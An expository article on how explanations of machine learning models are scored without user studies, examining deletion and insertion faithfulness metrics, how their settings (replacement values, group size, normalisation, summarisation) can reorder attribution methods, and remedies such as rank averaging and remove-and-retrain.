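# Arbitrariness and Validity of the Scores Used to Evaluate AI Explanations

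## How explanations are scored without asking users

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to account for what a trained model does. A neural network computes its output using millions of learned numbers, and a person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why the network labeled a photograph "dog". An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, or of what some part of the model does. Researchers have invented many methods for producing explanations, and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model on the same input. Anyone who wants to use one of these methods needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

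The direct way to evaluate an explanation is a user study, an experiment in which people rate explanations or perform a task with them. A cheaper way is to use a formula to compute a number from the explanation. This number is called a score (many papers say "metric"), and the quality it is meant to measure, such as simplicity or stability, is called a property. The property with the most scores is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does; some papers call it fidelity. Researchers disagree about how much trust these scores deserve, and the disagreement centers on what goes into the formulas.

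### Two classifiers and three kinds of explanation

Two small models serve as examples. The first classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures. It takes the brightness of every pixel and returns one number for each digit from 0 to 9, and the digit with the largest number is the label. The second classifies customer reviews, returning a positive number for a favourable review and a negative number for an unfavourable one. Its input here is "used to be my favorite", a phrase from a Yelp review quoted as an example in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021).

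An attribution gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for its importance to one output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, put it formally. For an input x = [x₁, …, x_N] and the model's output S(x) for one class, the attribution is a list R = [R₁, …, R_N], with positive values for features that raise the output and negative values for features that lower it. Laid over a picture of a zero, the list becomes a heat map. One simple recipe, Occlusion-1, removes a single feature at a time and records the difference:

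Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ set to 0)

The 0 is a replacement value, the thing that stands in for a removed feature. Grey, noise or a blur would also do.

A rationale is a set of features marked as important, without numerical scores. For the digit it might be the pixels of the two curved strokes, and for the review the words "used to be". (*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) instead uses "rationale" for the words that human annotators highlight, which may have little to do with the model.) A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model would have given another output. The model might classify the review as positive if it said "is still my favorite", and the zero as an 8 if it had a bar across the middle.

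### From a property in words to a ranking

An evaluator who wants to know which of several attribution methods is the most faithful has to make a choice at every step. The evaluator first writes a specification, a precise statement of what faithfulness requires in the use at hand, and then turns it into a formula that a computer can calculate. The formula has settings, called "hyperparameters" in papers, which the evaluator must choose before computing anything. The evaluator then selects a sample of inputs, averages the results over them, and ranks the methods.

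Ancona and colleagues illustrate how attributions depend on what "importance" means. In their example, a model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. An investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so the model's output is $115,000. If importance means the effect of one more dollar, the attributions are 1.05 and 10, and the second investment matters more. If it means the contribution to the total, they are $105,000 and $10,000, and the first matters more. Both are correct, as anyone can check by eye in a model this simple, but we can't tell from the word "importance" alone which one the user needed.

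The next choice is the value of n in Sensitivity-n, a test proposed by Ancona and colleagues. The test removes any n features together and checks whether their attributions add up to the resulting change in the output. The review phrase, with invented numbers, shows how much the result depends on n. This example omits "my" and treats the phrase as two parts. The classifier returns +2 for "favorite" alone, 0 for "used to be" alone, −1 for the two together and 0 for an empty text. Method A is Occlusion-1. Method B starts from the empty text, adds "favorite" and then "used to be", and records the change at each step. The errors in the table are the differences between the attributions and the true changes in output.

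| Method | "favorite" | "used to be" | Total error, one part removed at a time | Error, both parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | +2 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

An evaluator who sets n to 1 ranks A first, and one who sets n to 2 ranks B first. No method could pass both tests, because the first requires the values −1 and −3, while the second requires values that sum to −1. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared passes for every n unless the model behaves linearly, so someone has to choose which n to use.

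On real networks, Ancona and colleagues measured correlation instead of exact agreement, which required choosing more settings. They replaced removed features with zero, drew one hundred random subsets of features from each input for each value of n, gave every feature the same chance of selection, and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset. Occlusion-1 did best when few features were missing, and its correlation fell as n grew in all of their experiments. They also took one handwritten zero and removed its pixels in order of claimed importance, which is the idea behind deletion scores. At first, removing the pixels that Occlusion-1 ranked highest changed the output more. After about 20 pixels, the ranking from Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, had the larger effect. In their view, Occlusion-1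 describes each feature in isolation and Integrated Gradients describes many features acting together, so the result is not a defect in either method. This reading is reasonable, but it does not provide a single ranking for readers who want one.

### Three levels of evaluation

The most widely used division of evaluation methods, from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), has three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in a real task, such as diagnosing patients, and the researcher checks whether they do it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the comparison should include human-written explanations. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would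 have to change for the model to give a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formal quantity, such as the number of features a model uses, serves as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate for a class of models that somebody has already validated with people. For both of their example experiments, they note the assumption that someone has run the human experiments. The proxy's validity then depends on the quality of that earlier work. They add that proxies may also suit a method that is not yet mature, or a case where experiments on people would be unethical.

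*Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, a short 2016 survey by Bibal and Frénay, offers a simpler and slightly older division between heuristic and user-based evaluation. It covers whole models rather than explanations of single outputs. Its typical heuristic is size, measured by the number of rules in a rule list or nodes in a decision tree. Such counts work well enough for comparing one tree with another, but they can't be applied to a model without nodes. User surveys can compare models of any type. Bibal and Frénay found "almost no answer" in the literature to the question of whether heuristics match what users understand.

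Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, classified Doshi-Velez and Kim's first two levels as user-based and the third as heuristic. They then sorted a sample of published evaluation methods by what each examines: the explanation itself, the user's understanding, or the end the explanation is meant to serve, such as warranted trust or better decisions. They found no heuristic methods in the last group, but they admit that the sample is not representative.

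### The case for computed scores

Researchers score explanations with formulas first of all to save money and time. A user study needs participants, a careful design and often the approval of an ethics board, and Doshi-Velez and Kim grant that this may be beyond a machine learning researcher's means. Speed matters even more while a method is still in development. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of papers from 2014 to 2020, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) relay the argument that small changes to a method's parameters can easily generate thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could show to participants. Developers can also use a formula in training, optimising a model directly for the score it gives. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that the score may then stop being a reliable check.

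Scoring by formula is also more repeatable than user studies, since two laboratories that run the same formula with the same settings should get the same number, while two groups of participants may well differ. Nauta and colleagues quote the complaint that results from user studies are "rarely replicable or even comparable". Some tasks also need knowledge that participants lack. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that recognises bullmastiffs, a breed of guard dog. People who know little about dogs may prefer a heat map that covers the dog in general over one that picks out what distinguishes a bullmastiff. The same review also objects that user studies are expensive, citing a median wage of about two dollars an hour on Amazon's crowdwork platform in 2017. That figure better supports another objection that Nauta and colleagues record,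 that such platforms pay their workers badly.

One argument for not asking users is that they may reward the wrong explanations. Ancona and colleagues hold that people favour explanations close to their own expectations over those that reflect the network better. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* describes researchers who argued that their attribution method was superior because it alone marked "favorite" in the Yelp phrase as positive and "used to be" as negative, as a human reader would. But a classifier might ignore "used to be" altogether. A heat map that marked those words as important would then be high in plausibility, meaning that people would find it convincing, but low in faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues also argue that a person who sees an odd explanation cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault.

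Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. She warns that if persuasive methods do better in user studies, journals will publish them, other researchers will imitate them, and the bias toward persuasion will grow without anyone intending it. This is a position paper and reports no experiments.

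The psychological evidence is older and concerns explanations in general. In four experiments that Lombrozo reported in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), people tended to judge explanations with fewer causes to be better and more likely to be true. They gave up this preference when the probabilities clearly favoured the more complex explanation. *Explainable AI* (2017), which brought this work to the attention of AI researchers, draws the opposite lesson from the finding. It recommends simplicity as a criterion for explanations because simpler ones may work better when the main goal is to establish trust, an aim that Herman would call persuasion.

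These are fair reasons to want something other than people's opinions, but they do not show that the available formulas are any better. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports experiments with 1,150 participants in which no faithfulness score appeared to predict when an attribution method would help its users.

Dembinsky and colleagues, who last searched databases in January 2025, found 362 publications that proposed a score or a variant of one. They sorted the more than 400 individual scores into 41 kinds, 18 of which are meant to measure faithfulness directly. Comparing explanations with a known or annotated answer accounts for 119 of the publications, and removing features in order of importance accounts for 75, while eight kinds appear in only one publication each. These figures count proposed scores, so they do not show which ones people rely on. A review by Nauta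 and colleagues gives more information about practice. Of the 312 papers in it that introduced an explanation method, about one in three offered only selected examples as evaluation, and one in five included a user study.

### Arbitrary scores and invalid scores

A person who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale five times and reads 74 kg every time. The scale has high reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement across repetitions, samples or raters. But it has a problem with validity, which is how well a measurement captures what it claims to measure. A second scale gives 66, 73, 70, 68 and 73 kg. Its readings average 70 kg, but it is less reliable because a single reading can be off by as much as 4 kg in either direction.

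Computed scores have an advantage in reliability. A formula with no random step, run with fixed settings on the same model and input, returns the same number every time. If the evaluator draws random subsets of features or a fresh sample of inputs, repeatability needs to be checked. Repeatability is one of the main attractions of computed scores, but it is no evidence that they measure faithfulness or anything else of interest.

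Critics make two complaints about these scores that are easily confused. One is that a score is arbitrary, meaning that an equally defensible choice would have changed the result. Weighing people in pounds instead of kilograms changes the numbers but not the order from lightest to heaviest, so that choice doesn't matter. In the review example, the choice between removing one part of the phrase and removing both is just as free, but it reverses the ranking. The other complaint is that a score is invalid, meaning that it does not track the property it is meant to measure. Counting the words in a rationale involves hardly any choice, but the count may still be a poor guide to how easily people understand the rationale.

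Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, make both complaints when they write that the mapping from properties to metrics is "neither unique nor exact". The complaints are connected, because if two defensible settings are supposed to capture the same property but rank the same methods in opposite orders, at least one of the orders is wrong. A possible defence is that the settings measure different properties. The figures for the two investments differed only for that kind of reason, and a more precise specification would have removed the conflict. Whether this defence works has to be checked for each score. Arbitrariness is easier to test than validity, because anyone with a computer can change a setting and run the formula again. Testing validity requires something outside the formula, such as a model whose workings the researcher already knows, or people who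 try to use the explanation.

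## Settings that change a deletion score

A deletion score is computed by removing input features in order of claimed importance and reducing the resulting curve of model outputs to a single number. If an attribution ranks the features correctly, the output should fall quickly as the top-ranked features are removed. Ancona and colleagues, for example, removed the pixels of a handwritten zero in this way and obtained a curve of falling outputs for each attribution method. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes deletion and its reverse, insertion, as the most popular faithfulness scores. Changing the settings of either score can change which attribution method ranks first.

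### From a heat map to one number

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, give a general recipe that covers most scores of this kind. For an MNIST digit of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Cut the ranked list into K groups of equal size, G₁ to G_K. Groups of 28 pixels give K = 28.
3. Replace the pixels in G₁ with something uninformative, such as zeros or random noise. Then replace those in G₂ as well, and continue until nothing of the picture remains.
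4. After each replacement, run the model and record its output for the original label.
5. Reduce the recorded outputs to one number.

With S for the model's output, as before, the recorded values are

y_k = S(x with every feature in G₁, …, G_k replaced)

and y₀ = S(x) is the output for the intact picture. The usual choice for the last step is the area under the curve (AUC). When all steps have the same width, a simple version of the area is the average output:

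deletion score = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_K) / K

Lower is better, because a low average means that the output fell early.

A variant also takes the sizes of the attributions into account. The evaluator adds up the attributions Rᵢ in each group and correlates these sums with the drops in output across the K groups:

r = corr( Σ Rᵢ over i in G_k , y_{k−1} − y_k )

A higher score is better in this variant, which has several versions. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe one that uses the outputs themselves instead of the drops. Others remove random groups of features from the intact input, as Sensitivity-n does. *VARSHAP* (2025), which introduces an attribution method, reports using 100 random groups of six features each.

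### Group size and order

Removing pixels in small groups gives a detailed curve, but each group requires one run of the model. Removing one pixel at a time from a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph would take 50,176 runs. Wickstrøm and colleagues add that removing very few pixels can cause adversarial effects, where a tiny change to the picture flips the label for reasons unrelated to its content. Large groups need fewer runs but produce a coarse curve, which makes it hard to tell two methods apart. Some researchers set the group size to the width of the image (28 pixels for MNIST and 224 for ImageNet), which is convenient but has nothing to do with faithfulness.

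Papers from 2026 use other values. *READ* (2026) evaluates explanations of video models at 14 points, from 1/16 to 14/16 of the input removed, in steps of 1/16. *DEX-AR* (2026) tests models that describe images in words and goes from 0% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) uses ten steps for a model of brain recordings, a choice based on the data, because roughly ten electrodes are relevant.

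Evaluators also choose the order of removal. Most remove the highest-ranked features first, which tests whether the output depends on them. Removing the lowest-ranked features first tests whether the top features are enough by themselves to keep the output high. With the same replacement value, this second order is equivalent to insertion, where the evaluator starts from a blank input and restores the highest-ranked features first. *READ* explains that the two are equivalent because both present the model with the same partial inputs.

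The two orders can disagree about which method is best. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl et al., 2026) compared attribution methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For one of the two classifiers tested, the paper's own method, AHA, had a slightly better deletion score than a rival, TIS (0.138 against 0.142, where lower is better), but TIS had the better insertion score (0.638 against 0.611, where higher is better). Many papers avoid choosing between the orders by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which here puts TIS ahead, 0.496 to 0.473. The subtraction weights both orders equally, and a user who cares about only one of the two questions has no reason to accept that weighting.

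### The replacement value

How much the output changes when a feature is removed depends on the value that replaces it. Suppose a model's output is s = 2a + b and the input is a = 1, b = 3, so s = 5. If the replacement is zero, removing a lowers the output by 2 and removing b lowers it by 3. If the replacement is each feature's average in the data, say 0 for a and 2.5 for b, removing a still lowers the output by 2, but removing b lowers it by only 0.5.

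| Replacement | Outputs if a goes first | Outputs if b goes first | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3, 0 (average 1.5) | 2, 0 (average 1) | b first |
| Means | 3, 2.5 (average 2.75) | 4.5, 2.5 (average 3.5) | a first |

An explanation that ranks b above a scores as more faithful when deleted features are replaced with zero, and less faithful when they are replaced with the mean. Examining the model more closely can't settle which ranking is right, because the model is already fully known. Replacing a feature with zero compares the input with one that lacks the feature, while replacing it with the mean compares the input with a typical case, and b = 3 is already close to typical. The specification has to state which comparison the user needs.

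Picard and colleagues extend this to linear models with any number of features. If the replacement is zero, methods that rank features by weight times value, wᵢxᵢ, get the best possible deletion score. These include Integrated Gradients and Occlusion. They state that if the replacement instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, methods that rank features by weight alone, largest first, get the best score. These include Saliency, which uses the gradient of the output with respect to each feature.

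This second result appears to have the wrong sign. In the example above, adding noise with an average of 0.5 raises the output by 1 for a and by 0.5 for b, so starting with b, which has the smaller weight, gives the lower average output. The error does not affect the paper's main conclusion. The best order under noise depends only on the weights, while the best order under zero also depends on the input values, so in general no single ranking is best for both.

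Picard and colleagues also tested real networks, applying more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the deletion score with different replacements for the deleted pixels, from a collection of 11 that included zeros, two kinds of noise, average colours and shuffled pixels. The order of the methods changed considerably with the replacement. The insertion score gave a steadier order for the same network, although less so for a second one. They do not regard this steadiness as a good sign, because most of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike anything in the training data. Subtracting deletion from insertion did not help much either, as the order of 12 methods still depended on which of ten replacements was used. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, a 2025 paper that fills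 the gaps by inpainting, also ranks methods differently from existing scores.

The colour that zero represents depends on how pixel values are scaled. In MNIST, zero is black, the colour of the background, so replacing a background pixel with zero changes nothing. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), pixel values run from −1 to 1, so zero is grey. The paper acknowledges that every way of changing the input biases the evaluation in some direction, and it restricts its claims to the protocol it used.

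Columns in a table often depend on each other. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that replacing some columns with their means can violate these relations. For example, a record of a network connection might end up with no packets but an average number of bytes. The paper concludes that the specification of the score should cover the validity of the replaced inputs. Similarly, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the related infidelity score as a different metric for each distribution of changes to the input.

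There is also evidence that rankings can stay the same when the replacement changes. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, scored three methods on one image classifier with three replacements. The table shows insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
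| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The scores change considerably, but the order stays the same. This shows that a change of setting doesn't always change the ranking, though the evidence is limited. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM, the method they propose, on these same three replacements, so it should do well on all of them. The gap between the other two methods is 0.128 with noise and 0.038 with blur. A change of replacement can more easily reorder methods whose scores are close, and published comparisons often depend on small differences.

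### Normalisation and the final number

Attribution methods return numbers on very different scales, so evaluators often normalise them, for example by subtracting a heat map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Normalising this way doesn't change the deletion score for a single picture. The pixels keep their order, so the same groups are deleted in the same sequence and the area under the deletion curve stays the same. If the groups are equal in size, the correlation doesn't change either.

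Ignoring minus signs can change a deletion score, because a pixel with an attribution of −5 can move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* ranks pixels by magnitude. Whether strong evidence against a label counts as important depends on what the user means by importance, so we cannot decide this by measuring the model.

Scaling also matters when the evaluator combines attributions from several inputs. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* builds one removal order for a whole test set from the attributions of all its samples. It first divides each sample's attributions by their largest absolute value, so that no sample dominates the total. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values would serve the same purpose but could produce a different order. Scale also affects tests of language models. If two methods' attributions are distributed differently,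 the test can remove different amounts of information from the input, which makes the comparison unfair. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss of information.

The last setting is how to reduce the curve to one number. Suppose the model outputs 1 for an intact input. When the evaluator removes features in three steps, explanation P leads to outputs of 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and explanation Q to 0.7, 0 and 0. P causes the larger drop at the first step, but Q has the lower average.

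| How to summarise the curve | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drop (higher is better) | 0.6 | 0.3 | P |
| Average of all three outputs | 0.27 | 0.23 | Q |
| Average of the first two outputs | 0.40 | 0.35 | Q |
| Trapezoidal area up to the second step | 0.55 | 0.60 | P |

The trapezoidal rule in the last row joins neighbouring outputs with straight lines and includes the starting value of 1. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this rule and stops after 20% of the input. In the example, the choice of rule doesn't change which method wins over the whole curve (0.43 for P and 0.40 for Q), but it does if the evaluator stops early. With hundreds of steps, the two rules give nearly the same area, but with only a few steps, the difference between them can exceed the gap between two methods.

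The correlation variant also depends on the sizes of the attributions. If both explanations give their groups total attributions of 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is 0.33 for P and 0.43 for Q, so Q scores higher. If P's totals are 5, 2 and 1 instead, its correlation rises to 0.58 and P scores higher. P's average output remains 0.27 because the order of its groups is the same. The area is the better choice for someone who will read only the ranking, while the correlation is more useful to someone who will read the attribution values. For a user who looks only at the brightest spot in the heat map, the first drop may matter more than either.

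Researchers use deletion scores because they don't have a known correct explanation for an ordinary network. This also means they can't pick the settings that give the correct explanation the best score. Wickstrøm and colleagues say that researchers therefore tend to choose settings by their own judgment, often following earlier papers. Those papers use different settings, so a reviewer would accept a range of values.

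### Choosing settings after seeing the scores

Wickstrøm and colleagues asked how much someone could gain by exploiting this range. They compared Saliency with two other attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, and KernelSHAP estimates each feature's average contribution across many combinations of features. On MNIST, they computed the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, first with uniform noise as the replacement and then with blurring.

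| Method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 (last) | 19.31 (first) |
| Saliency | 20.23 (first) | 22.96 (second) |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 (second) | 24.87 (last) |

Both replacements are common in the literature, so a researcher who wanted to promote LRP could report only the second column, and the choice would not look unusual.

They then formulated the search for favourable settings as two optimisation problems. Let F(e, a) be the score of explanation e under setting a, and let A be the set of settings that other researchers would accept. In *intra-manipulation*, the evaluator looks for the setting that gives one method its best score:

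maximise F(e_m, a) over all a in A

In *inter-manipulation*, the evaluator wants one method to look good in comparison with its competitors:

maximise F(e_m, a) − Σ F(e_m′, a) over all a in A, where the sum runs over the other methods

Both formulas assume that a higher score is better, so the signs reverse for a deletion score. Set A contained the 18 combinations of three group sizes, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blurring) and normalisation on or off. If normalisation here means standardising each heat map, half of these duplicate the other half. Wickstrøm and colleagues always used the area as the final number.

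The experiments covered MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), PneumoniaMNIST (small chest X-rays) and ImageNet, with between 100 and 1,000 images from each. Intra-manipulation lowered every score by between 66% and 82%. Part of this fall may come from how the score is calculated, because the sizes of the scores suggest that the area is a sum over the steps rather than an average. The usual MNIST setting has 28 steps and gives scores of 20 to 25, while some other settings give scores above 50, which is more than 28 probabilities could add up to. If the area is a sum, doubling the group size, which halves the number of steps, would roughly halve the score even if the explanation were no better. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn against comparing these manipulated scores across methods, because each method may have received different settings.

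Inter-manipulation is the more informative test because it scores all methods under the same settings. The next table lists the lowest-scoring method in each case.

| Settings chosen to favour | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method (usual settings) | Saliency | Saliency | LRP | Saliency |
| LRP | **LRP** | Saliency | LRP | Saliency |
| Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | **Saliency** | Saliency |
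| KernelSHAP | Saliency | Saliency | **KernelSHAP** | Saliency |

On PneumoniaMNIST, each of the three methods can rank first under some settings. Across all four datasets, three of the eight attempts to move a method into first place succeeded (in bold). The failed attempts still made the results less clear. Saliency's lead over LRP on FashionMNIST shrank from 5.81 to 0.67, and its lead over KernelSHAP on ImageNet shrank from 3.79 to 0.45. The search may also have missed some reversals, because it maximises a difference in scores rather than directly optimising for first place.

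Some of the reversals are better supported than others. LRP wins by a wide margin on MNIST, scoring 37.79 against 46.23 for the runner-up. On PneumoniaMNIST, Saliency and KernelSHAP win by only about 0.4 in scores near 20, and the score tables give no margins of error. The experiments show that an evaluator can sometimes determine which method wins by choosing the settings, but that on some datasets these 18 combinations rarely change the winner.

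This can cause trouble even when researchers act in good faith. A researcher who tries two replacements and keeps the one with the "more sensible" result has done a small version of the same search.

### Ranking across many settings

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The evaluator computes the scores of all M methods under every setting in A, ranks the methods within each setting from 0 (lowest score) to M − 1 (highest), divides by M and averages:

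MRR of method m = (1/|A|) · Σ rank_m(a) / M, summed over all a in A

For a deletion score, a low rank is good. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but their formula gives a worst possible value of 2/3 for three methods. Averaged over the four datasets, LRP had the best mean rank (0.29), just ahead of KernelSHAP (0.31), and Saliency was last (0.41).

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. On ImageNet, Saliency has the lowest score under the usual settings and under all three manipulated ones, including those chosen to favour its rivals, yet its mean rank is the worst of the three methods. LRP's mean rank on ImageNet is 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.00, but a method that held the same rank in every setting would have a mean of 0, 0.33 or 0.67. Until someone recomputes the table, it is better to judge the proposal by its logic than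 by LRP's first place.

The proposal requires evaluators to report all 18 combinations, so they can no longer pick the best one in private. But this takes more computing time, which grows with every method and setting.

But the evaluator still has to decide what goes into A. In the model s = 2a + b, ranking b first is better with zeros and ranking a first is better with means, so the two rankings tie if A contains only these two replacements. Adding the medians, which often lie close to the means, would make ranking a first better in two of the three settings. Adding a small value close to zero instead would make ranking b first better in two of the three. Both additions are defensible. The set that Wickstrøm and colleagues used is similarly unbalanced, since two of its three replacements are noise and only one is blurring, the replacement that put LRP first on MNIST. They acknowledge that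 choosing the set requires expertise and that a badly chosen set can make manipulation easier.

The result also depends on which methods are compared, a limitation they also mention. Suppose P beats Q in three settings out of five, so P has the better mean rank. A third method, R, is then added, and it comes last in those three settings and between Q and P in the other two. With 0 as the best rank, P's ranks are now 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2, and Q's are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Q now has the better mean, although no score of P or Q has changed. Ranks also discard the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.4 counts as much as a lead of 8.

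Schinagl and colleagues use a simpler method, averaging the scores themselves over black, grey and blurred replacements. This preserves the size of the differences between methods, but gives more influence to whichever replacement spreads the methods furthest apart. They still list sensitivity to the replacement among the known shortcomings of these scores, and their supplement reports results for each replacement separately.

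Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a reason to be wary of averaging in general. They divide a faithfulness score into the comparisons it is based on, the rule for assessing each comparison, and the method of combining the results. They think that requiring explanations to be faithful does not settle any of these choices, and that the evaluator should justify each one by how the explanation will be used. Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons for the refusal. They examine a procedure that a US bank proposed for selecting these reasons, and find that the purpose of the notice supports some of the procedure's choices but does not settle others.

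If they are right, an evaluator should average only over settings that the intended use leaves open. An applicant who wants to know how their income compares with that of typical borrowers needs a typical income as the replacement value. Including zero in the average would mix in the answer to a different question. For open settings, such as 28 or 56 pixels per group, a ranking across settings is a reasonable check.

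Evaluators who use software still have to choose these settings. Quantus' *User guidelines*, which accompany a toolkit for computing such scores, list the replacement, the normalisation and the treatment of minus signs as settings that usually influence results significantly. They recommend scoring a random explanation as a control, and adapting the settings to the dataset and task. They also warn that the toolkit's developers had to fill gaps in the original papers by interpretation, because the papers often come without source code, sometimes lack a mathematical definition of the score, and may omit the settings. Two laboratories may therefore compute different things and report them under the same name, which weakens the claim that computed scores are easy to repeat.

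Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in their position paper *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that researchers put little effort into tuning these settings, which leaves room for manipulation. They call for standard metrics that resist manipulation and suit each use. These demands conflict, because a fixed standard would stop evaluators from searching for favourable settings, but the same value can be a poor choice for some data. If the standard replacement value were zero, for example, most pixels in an MNIST image would already have that value before the test began.

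## What a falling output shows when features are removed

Even if researchers agreed on one replacement value, they would still have to decide what a fall in the output means. Deletion scores assume that if the output falls when the evaluator removes features, the model relied on those features. But the output could also fall because a photograph with grey patches is an out-of-distribution input, and a model may behave erratically on it whatever the missing pixels showed.

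When an evaluator covers part of an image, the output can fall because the original content is gone or because of what replaced it. In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph an output of 0.90 for "dog". The evaluator covers a patch of background grass with grey, and the output falls to 0.50, so the grass looks important. The evaluator then fills the same patch with different, realistic grass, and the output is 0.88. Of the 0.40 drop, 0.38 comes from the grey patch and only 0.02 from losing that particular grass. This split assumes that the new grass gives no clue to the label. If dogs in the training data usually stand on grass, the new grass does give a clue, and 0.02 understates what the old grass contributed.

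Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to label them, but the original network could not use it.

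A random ranking can therefore get a good deletion score. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found that masking pixels at random lowered one network's output faster than masking them in the order given by Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights broad regions. A likely reason is that scattered masking damages the whole picture at once, while Grad-CAM's ranking leaves most of it intact at first. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also notes that most methods do worse than random erasing once enough pixels are gone.

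Insertion scores are more exposed to this problem than deletion scores because they start from a blank input. Picard and colleagues measured how far each partial image lay from the training data in the network's internal representation. Insertion accumulated 80% of its score on images far from the training data, while deletion accumulated 80% before the images had moved that far. The networks also confidently assigned a class to most of the "blank" images.

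### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a repair called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An attribution method ranks the pixels of every picture in the training and test sets. The evaluator replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures, and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking. The new network was trained on pictures with replaced pixels, so these pixels are no longer out-of-distribution.

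They tested 18 attribution methods on three datasets, training five networks for each combination of method, dataset and percentage. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels. The table gives some of the ImageNet accuracies in per cent.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
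| Edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 71.03 |

The edge filter marks outlines in the picture without using the network. VarGrad adds noise to the picture several times and ranks pixels by how much their attributions vary. Hooker and colleagues concluded from the first column that three common methods (the last three rows) were no better than random, while VarGrad and a closely related method were far better. The order is exactly reversed in the second column, but Hooker and colleagues put little weight on the reverse test because most methods score similarly on it.

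Retraining adds the assumption that what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels shows what the original network used. *GANMEX* (2020), which introduces an attribution method, objects that ROAR indicates the key features in the dataset more than those in a particular model.

A toy experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows how the two can differ, although they present it as evidence for retraining. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they considered the worst order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features.

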